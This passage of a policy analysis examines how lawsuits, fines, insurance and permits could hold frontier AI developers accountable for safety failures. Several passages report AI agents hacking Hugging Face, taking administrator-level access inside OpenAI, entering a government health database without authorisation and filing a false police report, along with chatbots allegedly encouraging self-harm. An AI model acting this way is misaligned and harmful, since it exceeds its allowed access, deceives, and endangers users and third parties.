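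But an enforcer has to start somewhere, and OpenAI's case was the best known. If the state is right that OpenAI also obstructed the investigation, that is another good reason to sue it first. Choosing one frontier developer over four others is not evidence of bias for or against large companies.

### What part SB 53 plays

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. If OpenAI broke SB 53, the state could still argue that this was an unlawful business practice, because California courts let plaintiffs use the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies is close to what SB 53 punishes, but SB 53 covers only the promises in a developer's published safety framework.

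The older laws have some practical advantages for the state.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the state has to prove | Breach of a specific duty, such as following a published framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with a right that many people share |
| Compute and revenue thresholds | Yes | No | No |
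| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | No fixed penalty |
| Orders to change how a company tests models | Not provided | Yes | Yes |

Under the older laws, Bonta doesn't have to establish how much computation the experimental models used, which OpenAI keeps secret. His office had also indicated before the hack that it would use these laws. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that the legislature wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly to cover new kinds of misconduct.

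But the state gives up a lot of money by not using SB 53, because one violation can cost a defendant as much as 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law. A lawyer with a strong SB 53 claim would normally put it first, so its absence from the title page suggests that Bonta's office had doubts about using the law here. The office may also want to gather more evidence and add the claim later.

### The Midas Project's complaints

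The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, thinks OpenAI has broken SB 53 in a way that doesn't depend on the size of any incident. It first accused OpenAI of violating the law in February 2026. In September, it alleged at least three violations that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

The September complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving the model a tier from one to three for each. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI has to apply.

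OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. It assessed them under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. That framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI published no rating for the risk that the Hugging Face hack had just illustrated.

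OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. That defense is weak if the newer document contains specific promises, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes.

OpenAI may have better defences. It could have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. The dispute would then be about how much SB 53 requires a company to disclose. The state might also have to prove that each model used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This case is still much easier to investigate than the hack, because anyone can read the framework and check whether the published reports contain the tiers. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

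No public fine or suit under SB 53 had followed by early December. The second complaint was less than three months old, and Bonta's office could be investigating it privately. The first complaint, from February, is better evidence of slow enforcement, but regulators often reject campaigners' complaints for good reasons, and no court has considered either one.

### The 2025 agreement

Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI that covered safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general oversee how charities use their assets. In 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors can pursue a public mission as well as profit, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object.

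The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta agreed to on October 27, 2025, left the nonprofit in control of the new company. The two states obtained a total of twenty concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, thinks the most important is the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

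A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. The company must also notify the state before making significant changes to its governance.

The agreement resembles a corporate settlement in that the authority gives up a legal challenge and the company promises internal reforms instead. But it differs in ways that make it harder to enforce.

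| | Deferred prosecution agreement | OpenAI's 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why the company signs | To avoid a conviction | To restructure without a legal challenge |
| Admission of a crime | Usually | None |
| Penalty | Usually a fine | None |
| Who checks the reforms | Prosecutors, sometimes with an outside monitor | The attorney general and a committee of OpenAI's own board |
| What the authority can do after a breach | Take the company to trial on the original charge | Go to court to enforce the promises |

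Bonta's bargaining power was greatest before the restructuring. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, while Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. A court would be very reluctant to take those shares back as a penalty for OpenAI's careless testing of a model. By contrast, the prosecutors in Boeing's case still had the original charge, though they chose not to use it.

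The terms are more ambitious than those of most settlements. Arlen and Kahan would order reforms when managers' interests conflict with shareholders'. OpenAI's directors must set aside shareholders' interests too, which makes sense if investors would gain from a rushed release while other people would bear much of the harm. It is unclear whether directors would follow such a rule without outside oversight. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, argued in CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* that the safety committee needed more independence.

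The hack happened about nine months after OpenAI signed the agreement. Bonta now blames it on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which the agreement was meant to prevent. If he is right, the agreement did not do enough. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether things would have been worse without it, or whether the committee ever considered the security of this test environment.

The agreement may have done more to help the investigation than to prevent the hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". But he still needed subpoenas, and he says OpenAI did not answer them properly. The title page of his complaint lists no claim for breach of the agreement.

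### OpenAI's own proposal

On August 21, a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. It wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

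This would close part of the gap. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An incident could qualify even if no one was hurt, and the word "could" in the definition means a near miss might count too. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify.

But the definition covers only harm to outsiders. The complaint describes a separate attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. That attack would not count unless it also threatened someone else's confidential information, although it is at least as worrying a loss of control. The advocacy groups' complaint says an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and that would not count either.

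The proposal puts little burden on OpenAI, since it had already announced stricter safeguards and its competitors would have to follow the same rules. A company under scrutiny also has an obvious reason to help write the definition of an incident. Still, the proposal is better than the current law, and legislators could accept OpenAI's argument for covering unreleased models without accepting its definition.

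### Quick enforcement or an unusable law?

The suit is good evidence that authorities do not simply leave frontier developers alone. California sued OpenAI, one of its most valuable companies, 118 days after the company disclosed the hack and a year after negotiating its promise to stay in the state. Those 118 days can't be compared directly with the more than six years Ireland's privacy regulator took to go from opening an inquiry into Google to a decision, because California's case has only just begun. OpenAI can afford to contest it for years.

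California couldn't use SB 53's incident reporting rules when frontier AI agents first hacked another company, but it may still be able to use other parts of the law. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its published framework and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. The state could have a case under either duty, and the Midas Project has pointed to public documents that the state could start with. If Bonta never uses SB 53 against OpenAI, the law's narrow definition of an incident will be only part of the reason.

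The older laws worked here mainly because there was an outside victim. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI, which told the public, and an investigation followed. In that investigation, OpenAI admitted to dozens of other losses of control that it had not made public, about two-thirds of the total. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim could have raised the alarm, and SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

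## Can lawsuits for damages reach developers that regulators do not?

Private lawsuits reach the richest AI developers more readily than small ones, because claimants and their lawyers want a defendant who can pay. One such lawsuit cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, about a hundred times the fine that Italy's data regulator imposed on OpenAI and a court later annulled. But an injured person must bring the claim and prove what caused the injury, and the threat of damages weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

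### Why lawyers prefer rich defendants

American lawyers who represent injured people usually work for a share of the damages, often about a third, and earn nothing if they lose. Suppose a lawsuit over a death would cost the lawyer $2 million to bring and has a 30% chance of winning $30 million in damages. If the developer can pay in full, the lawyer's expected fee is $3 million, so the case is worth bringing. If the developer has only $3 million in assets, the expected fee falls to $300,000. Even a certain win would bring the lawyer only $1 million, half the cost of the case.

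The suits over chatbots fit this reasoning. By December 1, 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that five private suits were filed against the company in two days that October. Four came from Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that had already helped file a dozen. But OpenAI also has more than a billion users, so it would attract many suits even if lawyers ignored its wealth.

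Families who said Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children sued Character Technologies, the much smaller company behind the service, along with its two founders and Google. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, notes that both founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there. The families therefore had a legal reason to sue Google, as well as a financial one, since Google is wealthy. They might never have sued a small developer with no rich partner.

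### Anthropic's $1.5 billion

Three authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on books from two pirate libraries. A judge ruled that copyright law did not excuse the use of pirated copies, and Anthropic settled. The $1.5 billion settlement covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each and is payable in four instalments ending in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

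Hardly any author would sue over $3,000. The case was worth bringing because it was a class action, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Copyright law also made the potential damages unusually large. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, without proof that the author lost any money. The maximum for 500,000 works would be $75 billion.

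A different judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, after balking at the deal and pressing the authors' lawyers to explain their fees, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several objectors have since appealed, which could delay the payments to authors.

The settlement is strong evidence that private claimants can make a frontier developer pay a serious sum. It equalled about three-quarters of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2025, although that revenue was growing fast. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because pirated files are easy to count and the law sets damages for each one, while nobody has a similar claim to $3,000 when a developer skips a safety test.

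### What secret settlements hide

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle a suit by a Florida mother who alleged that a chatbot had pushed her teenage son to suicide. The court documents do not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The companies also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reports, and Character's founders were part of the agreement.

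Without the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether the settlements would deter another developer. A chatbot company could treat payments of $100,000 per family as a minor expense, but payments of $50 million per family would give it good reason to redesign its product. The public also can't tell how much Google and the smaller company each paid, so these cases don't show which of them bore the cost.

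Secrecy can also affect later cases, because another family's lawyer won't know what a similar claim is worth and may not see the internal documents that persuaded the defendants to settle. A developer that expects many suits can settle the strongest one generously before a court rules against the company, then contest the weaker ones. Families often have good reasons to accept, since they avoid years of litigation and the risk of getting nothing, and some want privacy.

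### Proving that the model caused the harm

A claimant has to show that the developer breached a duty of care or that its product was defective, and that this caused the injury. OpenAI is contesting these points in a suit by a claimant who says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

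The causal chain is shorter in a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI could still argue that she would have stopped taking the drug anyway, or that something else caused her death.

Chatbot cases have an advantage over many other injury cases because the software keeps a record. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of a 15-year-old who died says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Such records are good evidence of what the model wrote, but they can't show what the boy would have done without it.

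That gap matters because civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 100 people would suffer an injury in a year without a chatbot, and the chatbot raises the number to 140. It has caused 40 injuries, but the chance that it caused any given one of the 140 is only 29%. If all 140 people sue with only these statistics as evidence, they all lose and the developer pays nothing. Statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

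Damages are even less useful when a dangerous event does little measurable harm. The four advocacy groups that sued five frontier developers in November 2026 are asking for a court order rather than money. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and others describes agents gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and attempting to hack a university's digital library. Such events might come before something far worse, but each could cause almost no financial loss. The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't offer damages. It also requires private claimants to have lost money or property, which an advocacy group may struggle to show.

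### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often to do so individually. This can defeat a class action over small losses. A customer who has lost $3,000 will probably drop the claim if arbitration would cost $20,000 in legal work.

These clauses have limits. A California judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration in a case about its dealings with OpenAI, but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. An arbitration clause also generally can't bind people who never agreed to it. The writers who sued Anthropic, for example, sued over their books, not over a service they had bought. Women who say Grok produced sexual deepfakes of them have brought a proposed class action against Elon Musk's AI company,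 and a federal judge declined to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

A small developer can also use an arbitration clause, since copying one into its terms costs almost nothing. But the clause helps most when a company has millions of customers, because that company is the most exposed to class actions. It would help little in a catastrophe, because most victims would probably be bystanders who never agreed to the terms.

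### When the harm is larger than the company

Damages have the same judgment-proof problem as fines, because a developer can't lose more than it has. If a developer with $10 million in assets could cause an accident that does $1 billion in harm, it weighs only 1% of that harm. If the accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $10,000. Liability therefore wouldn't give the developer enough reason to spend $200,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would benefit by far more than that.

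Shavell's analysis of the problem applies to companies of any size. If a company cares only about its assets *A*, and the harm *h* it could cause is larger than *A*, it takes into account only a fraction *A*/*h* of that harm. The table compares the small developer with one worth $850 billion, roughly the value that Florida's complaint gives for OpenAI.

| Possible harm | Share weighed by a $10 million developer | Share weighed by an $850 billion developer |
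| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 100% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.0001% | 8.5% |

Liability deters a frontier developer from risking a billion-dollar accident, but it hardly deters a small one. It is a weak deterrent for both when the harm is something like a severe pandemic. Victims of such a disaster would also collect much less than $850 billion from the frontier developer, because its value depends on future sales that the disaster might wipe out.

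In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while smaller private developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, but it has grown since, which makes survival more likely. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Damages could be higher, so his test can't show that even the largest companies could survive the worst case.

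The simple model also leaves out some of a company's reasons for caution. When a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this can make a company more careful than it should be, if a lawsuit is the most likely way for it to fail. If it is more likely to fail by running out of money, it spends even less on safety than the judgment-proof problem predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, because they are losing money and fear falling behind competitors more than they fear a rare accident.

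### When insurers improve safety

Insurance can partly solve the judgment-proof problem by making the developer pay a regular premium to cover a rare loss. An insurer covering the small developer's one-in-a-thousand risk of $1 billion in harm would have to charge at least $1 million a year. If the $200,000 safeguard eliminated the risk and therefore the premium, the developer would save money by installing it. The law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a company that can lose only $10 million has no reason to buy $1 billion of cover.

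This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is effective. Otherwise insurance may make things worse, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurers improve safety when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. He says his employer did not fund the research.

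On his account, insurers do best with rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the customer. One claim could ruin them, so they have to study the risk in advance instead of waiting for years of claims data. They also work harder when they cover a few large companies, specialise in one industry or belong to their policyholders (as mutuals do).

Trout's main example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 happened at a plant it insured. The industry then created its own inspection body and later a mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to that body. Trout considers the result unusually effective. Insurance can't be the whole explanation, however, because a federal regulator can also revoke a plant's licence.

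Insurers do less for safety when accidents are small and frequent, partly because customers and competition already push companies to fix those problems. Competing insurers may also charge too little to win business, and any research they pay for helps their rivals. Some find it cheaper to help a policyholder avoid liability than to help it avoid harm. Trout cites work on cybersecurity that describes insurers hiring lawyers who buried damaging information.

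Insurers have little data on AI accidents, and most of the expertise is inside the developers. Insurers might therefore have to set premiums by crude measures such as a company's size and line of business. Such premiums could discourage a developer from deploying models so widely, but wouldn't reward it for making them safer. Trout answers that insurers can refuse cover to companies without particular protections, as they already do in cybersecurity. That is reasonable for known precautions but doesn't help much with risks that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

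### What compulsory insurance would cost a small developer

Ordinary technology liability insurance typically costs 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout, according to Trout. A $1 million policy would therefore cost $3,000 to $30,000 a year, which a company with $2 million in revenue could usually afford.

Insurance against AI catastrophes would cost far more. Insurers told Trout that a policy that pays up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of that maximum. At 6%, a $100 million policy would cost $6 million a year, which is three times the small company's revenue but 0.012% of the revenue of a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

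Many big corporations own a captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. If a law requiring insurance allows captives, Trout expects the largest AI companies to use them, leaving smaller ones to pay outside insurers. The largest companies would then comply without an independent insurer examining their models, which would defeat much of the requirement's purpose. The law would fall hardest on small developers without any enforcement action.

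He would therefore ban captive insurers and require only a few frontier developers to carry insurance, each with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. He expects the ordinary insurance market to stop offering cover well below that amount, so he would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't.

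This design would spare nearly all small developers, but it would miss a small one with a dangerous model. Trout suggests that, if the law did apply to smaller developers, the amount of insurance required could grow with their activity. That would make premiums affordable, but a company with few customers can still have a model capable of great harm. Full cover for such a company might be impossible to buy, in which case requiring it would amount to a ban. A ban could be right for that company but disastrous for a harmless one that the law included by mistake.

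Insurance would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem at the largest developers, because even $20 billion of cover would pay for only 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

### Would the government rescue a frontier developer?

A company that expects a government rescue has less reason to fear a disaster. If the $850 billion developer thought it had an even chance of rescue, it would take into account only about 4% of a $10 trillion harm, instead of 8.5%. A ten-person company can't expect the same help, so the prospect of rescue would make liability a weaker deterrent mainly for large developers.

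Trout says a rescue requires a disaster big enough to force the government to respond and an industry important enough to prop up. He thinks some of the risks that experts warn about meet the first condition, and that AI is increasingly close to meeting the second because administrations of both parties see it as critical to security and the economy. Instead of bailing the company out, the government could pay for the emergency response, compensate victims itself, or give the company favourable loans and contracts.

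There is little evidence that this would happen. Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the companies responsible got little such charity, though they relied on the government's emergency services. A disaster could also turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, and make a rescue politically difficult.

A government that depends on a developer's models would need to keep them running, but it wouldn't have to protect the shareholders. It could let the company go bankrupt and pay for the models to stay in service under new owners. Shareholders who expected this would still have a reason to demand caution.

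### Protection in return for certification

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they accept more oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary. It would protect developers from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models, but not from consumer protection law, so suits like those by the attorneys general against OpenAI could continue.

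Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest federal certification modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. They think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards, though they acknowledge that capping liability doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do. A cap in effect creates the judgment-proof problem by law. With a $20 billion cap, a developer able to pay $500 billion would take into account only 2% of a $1 trillion harm, instead of 50%.

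One objection is that certification would protect only the developers that can afford it. Suppose certification costs $3 million a year. A frontier developer that expects $100 million a year in misuse claims would save $97 million. A small developer that expects $50,000 a year in claims would lose money by joining, so it would stay exposed to them. Business customers might then insist on certified models, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

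Ball's design addresses part of this objection. He wants several bodies to compete, including on cost, and he is mainly concerned with frontier companies. Lacking a certificate also shouldn't automatically make a small developer negligent. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio, where the court weighed the cost of a radio against the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer whose models could do little harm wouldn't have to spend $3 million on certification.

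The more serious problem is that, under Ball's proposal, a person injured by someone who misused a certified model could probably sue only that user, who is likely to have far less money than the developer.

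## Which penalties could a frontier developer not treat as a cost of business?

The fixed fines in American AI laws and bills are far too small to deter a frontier developer. A fine of a billion dollars or more, or a two-week suspension of its main model, might be enough. It is harder to find a sanction severe enough to deter that an authority would also be willing to use.

### How large the fine would have to be

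Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual sales skips a safety test and releases a model a month early, which raises that month's sales by 5%. It gains $208 million. If the chance of a sanction is 20%, the fine has to be about $1.04 billion ($208 million divided by 0.2) for the expected penalty to match the gain. At a 10% chance, the fine has to be about $2.1 billion.

The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue comes to $1.5 billion for this developer, which covers the first figure but not the second. The maximum is high enough only if the chance of a sanction is at least 14%.

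American penalties are far smaller. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a House proposal with a penalty of $1 million per violation, the same as California's maximum. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner went further in September 2026 with a bill that would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department. It would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The table applies each maximum to a single violation lasting 30 days.

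| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at a 20% chance | Share of the $208 million gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, House proposal | $1 million | $200,000 | 0.1% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $600,000 | 0.3% |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | 0.7% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 144% |

The gain is the least certain number here. It counts sales rather than profit, so if serving the extra customers cost half the added revenue, the necessary fines would halve. But customers who arrive early may also stay. If the 5% increase in sales lasted a year, the gain would be $2.5 billion, and with a 20% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be $12.5 billion, a quarter of annual sales.

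### The deterrence trap

In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), Columbia law professor John Coffee shows how the judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay a large enough fine, limits deterrence. In his example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of a sanction is 8%, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company can pay. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap".

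With *g* for the gain, *p* for the chance of a sanction and *W* for the company's wealth, a company is in the trap whenever

*p* < *g*/*W*.

A small developer with $1 million in assets that saves $200,000 by skipping a test falls into the trap if the chance of a sanction is below 20%. A frontier developer worth $850 billion that gains $208 million falls into it only if the chance is below about one in 4,000. In theory, the trap mostly explains why fines fail against small companies.

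In practice a large company reaches its limit much sooner. Much of a frontier developer's value lies in profits that investors expect later, and Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, doubts that banks would lend a recently convicted company the money for a fine. By his account, the bank Standard Chartered gained about $7 billion from illegal dealings with Iranian clients and paid $674 million. If the chance of a sanction was 25%, the fine would have had to be $28 billion to offset the expected gain, which he thinks would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank. Judges also "pull their punches" when defence lawyers warn of closed plants and lost jobs, and prosecutors may accept less to avoid years of appeals over whether a fine is unconstitutionally excessive.

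The trap is worse when a sanction is unlikely, as Coffee expects it to be for safety violations. Price-fixing often involves dozens of companies, any of which may reveal it. A single company can keep a safety violation secret, and its staff can tell themselves it was a judgement call.

### Percentages of revenue

A fine that grows with revenue at least stays in proportion to the company's size. If the gain from a violation is always 5% of a month's sales, a maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue deters companies of every size once the chance of a sanction reaches 14%.

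But a small developer's savings can be large relative to its revenue. For a company with $2 million in revenue, a 3% fine is $60,000. If the company saves $200,000 by skipping a test, it comes out ahead even if the authority catches it every time. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million removes that problem, but a fine near that amount would close the company.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how serious a violation was. A developer that also sells advertising would face a far higher maximum penalty than a rival that sells only AI, even if both skipped the same test. A well-funded lab with no sales would face almost no penalty, as under SB 53.

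### Penalties by the day

Daily penalties work best against a violation that the authority already knows about and wants to end. The developer in the example gains about $6.9 million for each day of early release, so a penalty of $7 million a day would make it stop. If the penalty were $250,000 a day for each violation, the authority would have to prove 28 separate violations to reach that amount.

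Warner has introduced a separate bill that would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at least 21 days before release. The bill sets a minimum penalty instead of a maximum, $100,000 for each day that an unregistered model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A minimum rules out token fines, but this daily amount equals about a minute of the frontier developer's revenue.

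A penalty of $100,000 a day would be devastating for a small developer. Bill text from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), which would create the same risk board, defines a frontier model by how well it performs at dangerous tasks and doesn't mention revenue, so a ten-person company could fall under it. If that company made $2 million a year, the penalty would use up its annual revenue in 20 days, or in eight at the Schatz–Warner rate. The main problem with daily penalties is that a small developer that honestly believed the law didn't cover its model couldn't afford to find out in court while the total grew. A judge could pause the penalty during a genuine dispute, but large companies would then have a reason to start one.

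### Taking back the gain

An authority could make the developer surrender whatever it gained from the violation. On its own, this never deters a company that cares only about average outcomes. At a 20% chance of a sanction, the developer in the example expects to give up $42 million and keep $167 million. Even at a 90% chance, it comes out ahead. To deter it at a 20% chance, the authority would also have to impose a fine of about $833 million.

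The gain is also hard to prove. A court would have to estimate how many customers would have signed up a month later anyway, and a model a company uses only internally may bring in no sales. For a small developer, though, this is the mildest financial penalty, because the company can't owe more than it gained. It may still struggle to pay if it has already spent the money.

### Fines paid in shares

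Coffee's answer to the trap is the equity fine, which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. The court orders a convicted company to issue the shares to a fund for crime victims, and the fund's trustee sells them. In Coffee's example, a company worth $20 billion is fined $4 billion, so the new shares have to make up 20% of the total after they are issued. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 25 million. Its existing shareholders would then own 80% of the company, which would still have all its cash and could keep paying its staff and creditors.

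Coffee (2021) wants shareholders to feel the penalty, and argues that cash fines now seem mostly to raise the share price. Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day of its record $5 billion penalty. That rise is weak evidence that the penalty didn't hurt, because investors may only have feared worse. Coffee accepts that the price often falls earlier, when the public first learns that the company is in trouble.

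An equity fine, paid in shares, would remove the practical limit on fining a frontier developer. For a company worth $850 billion, a $1.04 billion fine would be about 0.12% of its shares, and a $12.5 billion fine would be about 1.5%. Judges would have less reason to hold back, since nobody would lose a job because the company ran out of cash.

Coffee suggests that the law could limit the fine to twice the gain or twice the victims' losses. That limit would be too low for many safety violations. If a skipped test hurts nobody, the limit is twice the gain, or $417 million, which deters the developer only if the chance of a sanction is at least 50%.

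The law professor Mihailis Diamantis raises a more basic objection to all corporate fines in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Character Theory of Corporate Punishment*. He argues that they spread across everyone with a stake in the company and miss the individuals who could have prevented the crime. Coffee replies that big investment institutions own most of the shares in large public companies and could replace the managers. But he says these institutions are so diversified that they gain little from watching any one company. If a developer's founders control it, outside shareholders could lose money without being able to replace anyone. AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares, so an equity fine would hurt the employees Coffee intends it to spare.

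A small developer could pay an equity fine without running out of cash, which is an advantage over an ordinary fine. But few people would want to buy a minority stake in a ten-person company that a court had just convicted, and a company with nothing of value would still escape punishment.

Scotland and Australia have studied equity fines and drafted legislation, according to Coffee, but he thinks the United States is unlikely to follow.

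### Waymo's freeway ban

California showed in November 2026 how quickly a regulator can act when a company needs its permission to operate. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred from freeways the driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days earlier, three of the taxis had driven into a construction closure, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Another had apparently tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV acted without waiting for an accident. Waymo said the construction incident involved no injuries or collisions, reports Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

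The DMV imposed the freeway restriction without suing, by adding it to the permits that Waymo needs to operate and test driverless cars, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so delay costs the company money, whereas a company gains by delaying payment of a fine, as Ireland's uncollected billions show. The order covered only California, but Waymo soon stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

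This is good evidence that authorities can move fast against a large company, but it has limits. The restrictions the DMV imposed after similar incidents in May didn't prevent the new ones. The danger was also plainly visible on a public road. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes an industry journalist who says Waymo had its own reasons to cooperate, because it plans to expand to London and Japan and wants a reputation for safety.

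### Why nobody can suspend a model as easily

A developer doesn't need a permit to train or release an AI model in the United States. By contrast, states have long licensed vehicles, and a driverless taxi has to be on a state's roads to earn money there. With no permit to revoke, California had to sue OpenAI and ask a judge for orders, which could take years. New York requires frontier developers to register by January 1, 2027, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines as the penalties, not the withdrawal of a model.

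The European Commission has the power closest to the DMV's, because it can restrict a model's access to the European market. It had not used that power by early December.

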